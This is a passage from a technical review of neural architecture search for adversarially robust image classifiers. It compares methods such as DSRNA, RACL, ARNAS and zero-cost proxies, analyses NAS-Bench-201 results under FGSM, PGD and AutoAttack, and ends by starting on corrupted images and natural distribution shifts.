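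DSRNA, the search by Hosseini and colleagues, penalises steepness instead. Let $J_k(x)$ be the gradient of the network's $k$-th output with respect to the image. A small change of at most $\epsilon$ per value can shift that output by about $\epsilon \|J_k(x)\|_1$ at most. Averaging over $K$ outputs and $N$ images and reversing the sign gives a robustness score,

$$R = -\frac{\epsilon}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|J_k(x_i)\|_1,$$

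and the search minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} - \gamma R$. This treats the network as linear around each image, so it ignores the curvature that AdvRush penalises.

A second version of DSRNA replaces $R$ with a certified bound, a size below which no change to the input can alter the prediction. The algorithm encloses each operation's output between two linear functions and combines these limits through the network. The search computes the bound for the supernet's weights, but the final network gets new ones, so a high bound in the search does not guarantee that the final network is robust, although Hosseini and colleagues say that maximising such a score guarantees a robust architecture. When they certified the final networks, the average bound on CIFAR-10 was 0.0049, twice that of RobNet-large but less than a sixth of 8/255.

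DSRNA has the most surprising result in this literature. A version that combines both scores reportedly keeps 59.83% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and reaches 97.51% on clean images. Its final training used only a penalty on the same gradients, with no adversarial training. Two other DARTS-type networks trained with that penalty scored about 55% under attack, so even if these figures are right, the search would account for less than five points. RobNet, the other network in the comparison, was adversarially trained, which explains its much lower clean accuracy.

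There are good reasons to doubt the 59.83% figure. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, adversarially trained a DSRNA architecture and measured 44.87% under AutoAttack. The weights differ, so both results could be right, but only if adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 15 points. The FGSM comparison in *DSRNA* also seems to mix attack sizes. Hosseini and colleagues state a bound of 2/255, but their FGSM figures for RobNet are those Guo and colleagues measured at 8/255. Someone should rerun AutoAttack on the original DSRNA weights before anyone relies on the figure.

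RACL limits steepness everywhere, not just around the validation images. It does this through the network's Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, here the largest change in the output per unit of change in the image. Computing $\lambda$ exactly is impractical for a deep network. RACL draws the architecture scores from log-normal distributions, which makes $\lambda$ approximately log-normal too, and then requires it to stay below a target $\bar\lambda$ with a chosen probability $\eta$:

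$$\Pr(\lambda \le \bar\lambda) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \bar\lambda - \mu}{\sigma}\right) \ge \eta.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the mean and standard deviation of $\ln \lambda$, depend on the architecture. Gambella and colleagues list 55.32% for RACL under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Mok and colleagues and Ou and colleagues retrained the architecture and got 50.47% and 51.72%, respectively.

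### Clean and adversarial loss together

Minimising the loss on attacked images is the most obvious approach, but it doesn't always work. Mok and colleagues added FGSM or PGD attacks to a DARTS search, and the resulting networks reached only 46.2 to 48.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, less than ordinary DARTS. They suspect that fitting clean and attacked images in turn disrupted the search. The networks were also smaller than the DARTS network, with 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters against 3.3 million, which may explain part of the shortfall. Zhu and colleagues had more success with attacks inside the search, so the details of the method evidently matter.

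ARNAS, the search by Ou and colleagues, treats clean and adversarial loss as two separate goals:

$$\min_\alpha \big( \mathcal{L}^{\text{std}}_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha), \; \lambda \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha).$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is a fixed weight of 0.1. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, a step that lowers their sum can raise one of them. Suppose there are only two architecture scores, the gradient of the clean loss is $g_1 = (3, 0)$, and the gradient of the adversarial loss is $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their sum is $(2, 1)$. A small step against it lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, because the dot product of $(2, 1)$ and $g_2$ is negative.

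ARNAS instead recomputes the mixture at every step, choosing the $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes $\gamma g_1 + (1-\gamma) g_2$ as short as possible. In the example, $\gamma$ is 5/17 and the mixture is about $(0.18, 0.71)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.53, so a small step against it lowers both losses equally. If the shortest mixture has length zero, no small step can lower both losses.

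Ou and colleagues also changed the search space. Ordinary DARTS repeats one cell throughout the network, except at the two places where the feature maps shrink. ARNAS searches for one cell for the first two thirds of the network and a different one for the last third. The network it found had 85.92% clean accuracy and 52.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, the strong attack. DenseNet-121's clean accuracy was within 0.03 points of that, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.46%, which is 5.2 points lower.

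Most of that gain seems to come from the network's width ratio, which was chosen by hand. Networks of this type normally double the number of channels at both places where the feature maps shrink, so the three parts have widths in the ratio 1:2:4. Ou and colleagues used 1:2:2. They added the changes one at a time and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD. Allowing a different cell in the last third raised accuracy from 51.82% to 52.36%. Changing the width ratio as well raised it to 55.87% and added almost three points of clean accuracy. The new ratio puts relatively more width into the early layers, which work on larger feature maps and so need more computation. ARNAS needs 1.27 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 0.34 to 0.80 billion for the other searched networks in the comparison. Ou and colleagues infer that computation affects robustness.

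### Scores for untrained networks

Feng and colleagues go furthest in cutting the search cost. They score each architecture with random weights, before any training. Such a score is called a zero-cost proxy, and theirs has two factors:

$$R = -\exp(t\,\bar{k}) \times \frac{\big\| \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x + hz) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) \big\|_2}{h}.$$

The second factor is the curvature measure from AdvRush. The first contains $\bar k$, which says how similar the network's weight gradients are for different images. With $M$ layers and $N$ images,

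$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{MN^2} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta^m} \left(\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial \theta^m}\right)^{\!\top},$$

where $\theta^m$ is a sample of the weights in layer $m$. If two images give similar gradients, a training step on one also changes the output for the other, and the network usually learns fast.

The derivation starts from a known result about very wide networks: after $t$ epochs, the squared error on a set of images is at most $\exp(-\lambda_{\min} t)$ times the initial error, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of gradient similarities. Feng and colleagues apply this bound to attacked images, then replace both of its factors with quantities that can be computed without attacks. They replace the initial error with curvature. They also replace $-\lambda_{\min}$ on attacked images with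 $+\lambda_{\min}$ on clean images, because they observed that $\lambda_{\min}$ on clean images is higher in less robust networks. Finally, they approximate the smallest eigenvalue by the average entry of the matrix and set $t$ to five million to balance the two factors. After these substitutions, $R$ is no longer a bound, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts robustness in practice.

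The sign they chose at least agrees with Pang and colleagues, who found that consistent gradients and fast learning are associated with vulnerability. To test the score, Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 architectures from the DARTS space. Kendall's rank correlation between the score and robust accuracy was about 0.3, higher than for any of the other untrained scores they tried. A correlation of 0.3 means the score orders about 65% of pairs of architectures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

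The score $R$ is weak, but it still led to a competitive network. The researchers drew 1,000 random architectures, kept the one with the highest $R$, and adversarially trained it. The search took 0.017 GPU days, or 24 minutes, and the network reached 85.60% clean accuracy and 49.97% under AutoAttack, about the same as AdvRush. In a separate comparison, they judged candidates with an adversarially trained supernet, as Guo and colleagues had done. That search took 8.5 GPU days and led to a network with 50.79% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 52.00% for the one chosen by $R$, though the latter was 0.7 points less accurate on clean images.

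The score may be better than its correlation suggests. Alternatively, most architectures in the DARTS space may be about equally robust after adversarial training, so almost any selection method would find a decent one. Adversarially training a few randomly chosen architectures with the same recipe would help decide between these explanations, but the paper's main comparison doesn't include this baseline.

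### One recipe and AutoAttack

Mok and colleagues, Ou and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues used nearly the same recipe for adversarial training, so their CIFAR-10 results can go in one table. The table includes three searches not yet described. NADAR adds layers to an existing network to make it more robust. WsrNAS, whose network is called WsrNet, is designed for robustness over a range of attack sizes. ABanditNAS gradually discards operations that seem unlikely to help against attacks.

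| Network | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand-designed* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 84.09 | 45.86 | 43.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.95 | 50.49 | 47.46 |
| *Searched for clean accuracy* | | | |
| DARTS | 85.17 | 50.45 | 46.79 |
| P-DARTS | 85.37 | 51.32 | 48.52 |
| *Searched for robustness* | | | |
| RobNet-free | 85.00 | 52.09 | 48.56 |
| AdvRush, trained by Mok and colleagues | 87.30 | 53.07 | 50.05 |
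| AdvRush, trained by Ou and colleagues | 85.59 | 52.76 | 49.28 |
| RACL, trained by Mok and colleagues | 84.63 | 50.62 | 47.64 |
| RACL, trained by Ou and colleagues | 83.97 | 52.13 | 48.59 |
| DSRNA | 80.93 | 49.11 | 44.87 |
| NADAR | 86.23 | 53.43 | 50.44 |
| WsrNet | 83.94 | 47.17 | 43.91 |
| Zero-cost proxy | 85.60 | 52.75 | 49.97 |
| ARNAS | 85.92 | 55.87 | 52.66 |
| ABanditNAS | 90.64 | 50.51 | 16.03 |

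Training the same architecture twice changed its AutoAttack score by 0.8 points for AdvRush and 0.95 for RACL, so differences of a point or less mean little. P-DARTS, whose search did not score robustness, does about as well as RobNet-free and RACL, and better than DSRNA and WsrNet. AdvRush leads P-DARTS by 0.8 or 1.5 points, depending on who trained it. The zero-cost network leads P-DARTS by about 1.5 points and NADAR leads it by 1.9. Only ARNAS has a clearly larger lead, and it uses the most computation of the searched networks for which Ou and colleagues list a figure.

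NADAR's parameter and operation counts are uncertain. Ou and colleagues report 4.4 million parameters and 0.7 billion operations, while Gambella and colleagues report 50.6 million and 7.4 billion for the same clean and PGD accuracies. NADAR adds layers to a full network, so the smaller numbers may cover only the added layers. If so, NADAR is about ten times as large as most rival networks found by search, and its lead over them is little evidence of the quality of its search.

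ARNAS loses its lead on harder datasets. Under 20-step PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 21.49%, compared with 22.74% for P-DARTS and 24.83% for a hand-designed WideResNet. Under FGSM, ARNAS scored 50.00% and the WideResNet 27.82%, which Ou and colleagues take as proof that searched networks can transfer to complex tasks. ARNAS's drop under PGD, a stronger attack, suggests otherwise. The zero-cost network also dropped on Tiny-ImageNet, from 32.81% under FGSM to 15.72% under PGD.

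ABanditNAS provides the clearest argument for testing with AutoAttack. It scored 81.31% under FGSM, about 19 points more than any rival, and 50.51% under 20-step PGD, which looks normal. Its score fell to 45.73% under 100-step PGD and 16.03% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking would produce this pattern. For every other network in the table, the AutoAttack score was only 2.6 to 4.2 points below the 20-step PGD score. PGD is therefore a fair guide to most adversarially trained networks, but no one could have identified ABanditNAS as the exception from the 20-step results alone.

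Many searches have still not faced this test. The May 2026 survey by Gambella and colleagues lists nine searches for adversarial robustness in its tables of results: the six that target resistance to attack, and three that also limit the network's size or energy use. It gives an AutoAttack score for none of them. Scores for five appear in the table above (AdvRush, RobNet, RACL, NADAR and WsrNAS). For the other four, the survey has only weaker evidence:

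- the search by Zhu and colleagues: 52.65% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD;
- ANAS, which prunes channels: 51.53% on CIFAR-10 under PGD;
- REASON, which uses a robustness estimate that does not depend on any particular attack: 18.27% on ImageNet under 100-step PGD;
- RoHNAS, which also minimises energy, memory and delay: 86.07% on CIFAR-10 under what the survey calls "adv noise".

The last figure is so much higher than the others that the attack was probably much weaker.

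### Conflicting design lessons

The papers disagree about which features robust architectures share. One would expect them to agree if these searches had found a real cause of robustness. Guo and colleagues found that extra connections, including skip connections, help. Mok and colleagues found that robust networks had fewer skip connections and pooling operations, and more separable convolutions. In 40 architectures from repeated ARNAS searches, the cells in the last third of each network tended to have no skip connections and to use dilated convolutions, which take inputs from a wider area and have fewer trainable weights in this search space.

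The papers also conflict on how size affects robustness. Mok and colleagues associate robustness with more parameters, while Ou and colleagues think it comes from having fewer parameters in the last cells. Pang and colleagues made the DARTS cell more robust by deepening it, although without adversarial training, but Mok and colleagues saw no clear relationship between robustness and width or depth.

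Feng and colleagues found that most of the 100 architectures with the highest zero-cost scores had no skip connections. Networks without skip connections are hard to train, so the researchers think the score overrates them. A pattern among high-scoring architectures may therefore reflect a flaw in the score.

### Rules that people derived by hand

Simple design rules compete with all these searches. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) studied how width and depth affect adversarially trained networks. They started from WideResNet-34-10, a standard choice in research on defences, and varied its configuration by grid search. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the resulting network, WRN-34-R, as the product of three observations about width and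 depth. A grid search is also a small architecture search, but this one produced a rule that others can apply without running their own search.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends this to a family of networks called RobustResNets, which combine a redesigned residual block with a scaling rule for dividing a given amount of computation between depth and width. The paper reports that these networks consistently beat standard WideResNets and earlier robust architectures. The best reached 63.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, using 500,000 extra training images.

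Changing the activation function is even simpler. Most of these networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps at zero. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation during adversarial training and reports that this helps across many experiments. AdvRush searches for arrangements of operations that make the loss smoother, but every convolution block in the DARTS search space includes ReLU, so a search there could not have found this change.

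It is still unclear whether such rules match the searched networks under equal conditions. The 63.7% is 11 points above ARNAS, but ARNAS had no extra images, and RobustResNets use 5 to 40 billion operations per image, at least four times as many as ARNAS. Ou and colleagues compared ARNAS with WRN-34-R directly by making adversarial examples on each network and testing them on the other. WRN-34-R correctly classified 77.09% of the examples made on ARNAS, and ARNAS correctly classified 70.03% of those made on WRN-34-R. Here too, the hand-derived network, WRN-34-R, had trained on 500,000 extra images. Isolating the effect of architecture would require scaling both designs to the same amount of computation, training them on the same images and running AutoAttack on each. The ARNAS experiments suggest that such a test might find little advantage from search, because a fixed width ratio added 3.5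 points under PGD, while the freedom to use a different cell in the last third of the network added 0.5.

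## What evaluating every architecture in a search space shows

When AdvRush or ARNAS beats its rivals by a point or two, nobody knows whether the same search space contains a much better architecture, or whether a randomly chosen one with the same training would have done as well. Both questions can be answered in a space small enough to evaluate completely, such as NAS-Bench-201, which has 15,625 cells, 6,466 of them distinct.

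Dong and Yang built NAS-Bench-201 to make search methods comparable. Papers at the time differed in search space, training recipe and data split, so a better final network didn't show that the search behind it was better. In NAS-Bench-201 every candidate has the same skeleton, three groups of five identical cells with 16, 32 and 64 channels, and only the cell changes. Dong and Yang trained the candidates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-16-120, a set of photographs from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. They also released the trained weights, so other researchers can attack the networks without training them again.

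Once someone has attacked every network in the search space, researchers can use a table of the results to simulate a search for robustness a hundred times, which averages out luck, and compare what it finds with the most robust network in the space. They can also calculate how two measures relate across all the networks rather than only the few that a search picked.

### Attacks after standard training

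Jung and colleagues produced such a table for networks with standard training. They ran FGSM, PGD and two attacks from the AutoAttack suite (APGD and Square Attack) at several perturbation bounds, and measured accuracy on corrupted images.

Architecture affects robustness in their data. On CIFAR-10, 408 of the architectures have the same number of parameters, yet their mean accuracy under attack ranges from about 21% to 40%. Neither size nor training recipe can explain this spread, because both are the same for all 408. Clean accuracy might explain part of it, since networks of equal size can differ in how well they classify ordinary images.

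Jung and colleagues then simulated several searches on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 1/255. Searches that selected for clean accuracy found architectures with about 18 to 19% accuracy under APGD. Selecting for FGSM accuracy raised this to 21 to 23%. The best architecture in the space reaches 54%.

In a space too large to evaluate in full, the researchers would have reported a gain of a few points without knowing they had missed another 30. The FGSM score takes little compute, but it is a poor guide to which architectures best withstand APGD. The missing 30 points may not be worth having, however. APGD follows gradients, so gradient masking could account for some of them, and the architecture that reaches 54% may not classify clean images well.

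Using the FGSM score to guide local search did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. The search reached 56.57% on them when guided by the FGSM score and 56.90% when guided by clean accuracy.

### Predictions from untrained networks

The previous section described searches that replace attacks with a measure of how steep or curved the loss is. Jung and colleagues tested two such measures across the whole space, one based on the Jacobian (the gradients of the outputs with respect to the image) and one on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). Both correlated less closely with robust accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. This is unsurprising, because derivatives at an image describe only its immediate neighbourhood, and a stronger attack moves further from the image or finds a more complicated path.

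In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tested whether many weak measures could predict better in combination. They collected 15 measures for each of the 6,466 architectures, including the number of parameters and several scores for untrained networks. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the forest predicted, with attacks at 1/255.

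| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Clean accuracy is the easiest to predict on every dataset, but which attack's accuracy is harder to predict depends on the dataset. PGD accuracy is harder to predict than FGSM accuracy on CIFAR-10 and easier on ImageNet-16-120.

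A single measure is often enough to predict clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most useful measure predicted clean accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.84. For accuracy under attack, its $R^2$ was about zero with APGD and −0.31 with PGD, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This is evidence against searching for robust architectures with one score that takes little compute, at least when the final network gets standard training.

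The forest was fitted to data from more than 5,000 architectures that others had already trained and attacked, so replacing a search with this method would still take a lot of computation. But the forest's success shows that robust accuracy at 1/255 depends on the architecture in a predictable way.

### The same space after adversarial training

A user who cares about attacks would normally use adversarial training, so Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, trained all 6,466 architectures again adversarially. They used three datasets and three random starts, for a total of about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours. Each run lasted 50 epochs and used seven-step PGD at 8/255. They tested the networks against FGSM and 20-step PGD at bounds of 3/255 and 8/255, and against AutoAttack at 8/255.

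Switching from standard to adversarial training improves robustness more than any choice of architecture. On CIFAR-10, the most robust architecture after adversarial training keeps 69.2% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation bound of 3/255. The best one after standard training keeps 54% with a bound of only 1/255, though against APGD, a somewhat stronger attack.

After adversarial training, clean accuracy and PGD accuracy at 8/255 rank the architectures in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.985. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 across 63 adversarially trained ImageNet models, but published models may differ in training as well as architecture, and training against larger attacks usually raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Training every network with the same recipe removes that trade-off from the comparison, leaving the differences in how well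 the architectures learn. Robust accuracy then rises with clean accuracy, as it does under natural shifts, and subtracting this trend leaves very little robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

A search for robustness should therefore gain little over a search for clean accuracy, which here again means accuracy on unmodified images after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues ran three kinds of search 100 times each on CIFAR-10, allowing each run to look up 150 architectures.

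| Search | Score used | Clean accuracy found (%) | PGD accuracy found, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Clean | 77.9 | 47.0 |
| Random search | PGD | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| Regularized evolution | Clean | 79.1 | 47.6 |
| Regularized evolution | PGD | 78.9 | 47.8 |
| Local search | Clean | 79.6 | 47.8 |
| Local search | PGD | 79.4 | 48.1 |
| Most robust architecture in the space | – | 79.4 | 48.2 |

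Scoring architectures on their accuracy under PGD attack raises robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Wu and colleagues are right that searching with these scores finds more robust architectures, but the gain is tiny. Some of it may not be real, because the scores that guided the search seem to come from the same test images as the final results.

Replacing random search with local search gains more, 0.8 to 1.0 points. Even so, random search ends up within 1.2 points of the optimum, because many architectures near the top are about equally good and 150 random draws nearly always include one of them.

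Choosing a bad search method lowers accuracy far more. First-order DARTS found architectures that averaged 21.3% accuracy under PGD and only 33.2% on clean images. A method that does well in one search space may also do worse than random search in another. AdvRush was among the best methods in the DARTS space, but here it reached 33.0% under PGD, 14 points less than random search. AdvRush builds on DARTS, so both may have produced architectures with too many skip connections, a problem that Zela and colleagues described.

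Wu and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. They grouped the architectures by the number of edges deleted with zeroize and tested the most robust one in each of the five groups. In the networks with up to three deleted edges, iterative attacks did better than one-step attacks, PGD did slightly better than Square Attack, and larger perturbation bounds reduced accuracy to zero. In the network with four deleted edges, Square Attack did one point better than PGD, which is a weak sign of masking. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the results near the top of the table.

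### Why the two orders agree

Wu and colleagues offer a theory that helps to explain the agreement. It concerns the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of gradient similarities behind the zero-cost score of Feng and colleagues. For very wide networks, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most of the order of

$$L \sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}},$$

plus a term that does not depend on the architecture. $L$ is the number of layers, $y$ the vector of labels, $N$ the number of training examples and $K$ a version of the kernel.

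The kernel used in each bound depends on the training and on the kind of error. With purely adversarial training, the bound on clean error uses the kernel for attacked images. The bound on robust error uses the kernel for images attacked twice, with the second attack starting from the result of the first. If these two kernels rank architectures alike, the two bounds will too.

Wu and colleagues computed a score from each version of the kernel and compared it with PGD accuracy at 8/255. The rank correlation was 0.598 for the kernel on clean images, 0.610 on attacked images and 0.619 on images attacked twice. They present the increase as support for the theory, and it is in the predicted direction, but it is so small that attacking the images hardly changes which architectures score highest.

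The positive sign is puzzling because, in the DARTS space, the score of Feng and colleagues penalises architectures for similar gradients. The two groups summarise the kernel differently, which may contribute to the disagreement. Another possibility is that NAS-Bench-201 contains many cells that barely learn, so a score that detects learning also picks out the more robust networks, while most DARTS cells learn well enough for other differences to show.

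### Choosing an architecture before adversarial training

Jung and colleagues measured the same 6,466 architectures as Wu and colleagues, so their results can be combined to find which measurement after standard training best predicts robustness after adversarial training. This matters to anyone who wants to search with standard training, which takes less compute, and adversarially train only the architecture they select.

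Spearman's correlation $r$ can be turned into a typical difference in rank. If $d$ is the difference between an architecture's positions in two lists of length $n$, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \quad \text{so} \quad \sqrt{\text{mean } d^2} \approx n\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{6}}.$$

The table applies this to the correlations Wu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Each row compares a measurement with PGD accuracy at 8/255 after adversarial training.

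| Measurement | Rank correlation | Typical difference in rank (of 6,466) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 | 320 |
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 0.970 | 460 |
| FGSM accuracy at 8/255, standard training | 0.937 | 660 |
| PGD accuracy at 8/255, standard training | 0.382 | 2,080 |
| Random order | 0 | 2,640 |

Clean accuracy after standard training predicts which network will best resist PGD after adversarial training better than PGD accuracy after standard training does. Ranking networks by the latter is little better than ordering them at random, even though it seems the more relevant measurement.

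Architecture 13,714 in the benchmark has the highest clean accuracy after standard training and is among the ten most robust architectures after adversarial training. But that top ten includes none of the ten architectures with the best average accuracy under attack after standard training.

This is a serious problem for papers that compare the robustness of searched and hand-designed networks without adversarial training. Their rankings under PGD may be correct for undefended networks, but they are little help in choosing an architecture for a defended one. Devaguptapu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 between clean and PGD accuracy in the ten networks they compared. Across this whole space, with one standard training recipe, the correlation is 0.322, so the strong negative relationship probably came from the recipes or from the particular networks in that comparison.

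### Whether the low correlation is only noise

A less interesting explanation for the 0.382 is that an attack at 8/255 is very strong for a network with standard training. The architectures that a search for clean accuracy finds already fall to 18 or 19% under APGD at 1/255, and Valentim and colleagues measured accuracies at or near zero for undefended networks at 8/255. If one network gets 12 of 10,000 images right and another gets 15, their order is close to random. A ranking that consists largely of such differences can't predict anything, whatever the architectures are like.

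The FGSM result supports this explanation. FGSM is a weaker attack, so it leaves the networks with clearly different accuracies, and ranking them by accuracy predicts robustness after adversarial training at 0.937. Attacking networks that had standard training can therefore be informative, as long as the attack doesn't defeat nearly all of them.

It would be a mistake to conclude that FGSM accuracy is merely clean accuracy under another name, although the two have a correlation of 0.891. A partial correlation estimates how well two measures agree once one has removed what a third measure predicts about both. With $x$ for PGD accuracy after adversarial training, and $y$ and $z$ for FGSM and clean accuracy after standard training, it is

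$$\frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.937 - 0.970 \times 0.891}{\sqrt{(1-0.970^2)(1-0.891^2)}} \approx 0.66.$$

FGSM accuracy therefore adds information, but it can add only a little because clean accuracy alone already accounts for about 94% of the variation in rank. The same calculation for PGD accuracy after standard training gives 0.30.

Differences between datasets also fit the noise explanation. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures under multi-step attacks on one dataset does not hold on another. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found similar rankings on all three datasets after adversarial training, when the networks keep enough accuracy to compare.

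But noise can't be the whole explanation. Two unrelated rankings of 6,466 architectures would rarely have a correlation beyond ±0.03 by chance, so 0.382 reflects some real agreement. Low accuracy doesn't always make the ranking random, either. When Wu and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks on images with severely reduced contrast, accuracy collapsed, but its correlation with PGD accuracy at 8/255 was −0.574, so the ranking had partly reversed.

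The results at 1/255 are stronger evidence. The best architecture keeps 54% accuracy under APGD, and Lukasik and colleagues could predict much of the variation from untrained networks, so the differences between architectures are real. But searches for clean accuracy found architectures that keep only 18 to 19%. Since high clean accuracy goes with robustness after adversarial training, the architectures that best withstand a small multi-step attack after standard training seem to differ from those that do best after adversarial training, at least among the top performers.

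Most likely, noise hides part of a real but imperfect relationship. Correlating PGD accuracy at 1/255 after standard training with PGD accuracy after adversarial training would show how strong the relationship is. Both sets of results are public, so this would take no new training.

### Agreement at the top of the list

Only the top of the ranking matters for a search, and the agreement there is weaker than one would expect from the figure of 0.985. Wu and colleagues observe that the rankings by clean and PGD accuracy match well among the worse architectures and differ more among the better ones.

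Their check for gradient masking suggests why. The most robust architecture with no deleted edges has 79.5% clean accuracy and 48.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The best with three deleted edges has 74.6% and 44.4%, and the best with four has 53.2% and 31.9%. A cell with so few edges left does badly on every kind of image, so thousands of easy comparisons between good cells and weak ones raise the correlation without helping anyone choose between two good cells.

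Even at a rank correlation of 0.985, an architecture's two ranks typically differ by 320 places. This matters little in NAS-Bench-201 because the leading architectures perform so similarly that local search on clean accuracy still comes within 0.4 points of the optimum. For comparison, an accuracy of 48% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.5 points.

The small differences among the best architectures also help to reconcile these results with those of Mok and colleagues, who changed the ranking of seven competitive networks just by changing the weight decay. Wu and colleagues used a single training recipe, so such changes can't be seen in their table. With another recipe, the weak cells would probably still be weak, but the ten best architectures might well be different.

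Those ten designs look much alike under the recipe Wu and colleagues used. Most of their edges carry 3×3 convolutions, and edge 4 usually carries a skip connection. If they number the edges in the usual order, edge 4 leads straight from the cell's input to its output, as in a ResNet block. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that cells with more connections withstand attacks better after adversarial training. The best designs in the complete search are also close to what a person would have drawn, though the space offers few alternatives.

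That last restriction matters when comparing the 0.3-point gain here with the gains of several points in the previous section. The skeleton of NAS-Bench-201 fixes the number of cells and the width of every stage. Most of the gain that Ou and colleagues reported for ARNAS came from changing the relative widths of the stages, which a search in this space can't do. So a robustness score could still help in a space with more freedom. But these results mean that anyone who reports such a gain should also run the same search on clean accuracy, train both winners adversarially and compare them.

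### Transformers and larger images

NAS-Bench-201 contains only networks built from small convolutional cells, tested on images of at most 32×32 pixels. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch draw information from the others. Training thousands of these separately would be very expensive. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 transformer architectures, 1,000 from each of three existing supernets, using inherited weights. The tests used images at ordinary ImageNet resolution and included eight datasets of corrupted, redrawn, computer-generated or unusually difficult pictures.

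Unlike NAS-Bench-201, this benchmark only samples its search space, so the true optimum remains unknown. It also depends on inherited weights ranking architectures correctly. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that subnetworks with inherited weights perform as well as separately trained ones, but equal average performance does not guarantee the same ranking. The benchmark includes no adversarial attacks, so it can't show whether the 0.985 figure holds for transformers.

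Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted images less well than the NAS-Bench-201 results would suggest. Ho and colleagues divided the range of model sizes in one supernet into 30 intervals and picked the architecture with the best clean accuracy in each. These architectures were generally not the most accurate on shifted images. The two measures agreed most closely on ImageNet-P, whose images differ least from ordinary ones.

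The correlation may be low partly because the architectures hardly differ in clean accuracy. It varies by only 0.6 to 2.3 points within each supernet, while accuracy under shift varies by 2.7 to 4.9 points on average. In this respect, the architectures resemble the top performers in NAS-Bench-201 more than its full set, which includes cells that perform very poorly and raise the correlation. The low correlation here and the high one in NAS-Bench-201 could therefore be compatible.

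Ho and colleagues also tested scores that predict accuracy without training. On average across the shifted datasets, the best score designed for the purpose had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with accuracy under shift, while parameter count had 0.36. The standard deviations across datasets and supernets were about 0.23, so that difference is meaningless, but the elaborate scores did not clearly beat a parameter count. CroZe, a score designed for adversarial robustness in convolutional networks, reached only 0.30.

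The embedding dimension, the number of values with which a transformer represents each patch, was the best architectural predictor of accuracy under shift. To check this without inherited weights, Ho and colleagues trained several versions of ViT-B-32, a standard hand-designed transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. They then tested these versions on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Raising the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 increased accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding four layers reduced it to 37.8%.

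A gain of 6.7 points is large for such a small change. However, Ho and colleagues do not report the clean accuracies of these retrained networks, so the wider one may just be a better classifier overall.

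## Corrupted images and natural shifts

Resistance to attack doesn't necessarily help with images that no attacker has altered. When Recht and colleagues tested a standard adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was almost exactly what its accuracy on the original test set predicts. Gains from searching for resistance to attack are therefore little evidence that searched networks handle re-collected or corrupted images better. Showing that requires testing whether they are more accurate on such images than their accuracy on the original test set predicts.

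### Searched networks beside hand-designed ones

NASNet and PNASNet stack cells found by search, and each comes in a large and a mobile version. MnasNet is a network for phones, also found by search. A search found the smallest EfficientNet, B0, and a scaling rule enlarges it to B1, B2 and so on.

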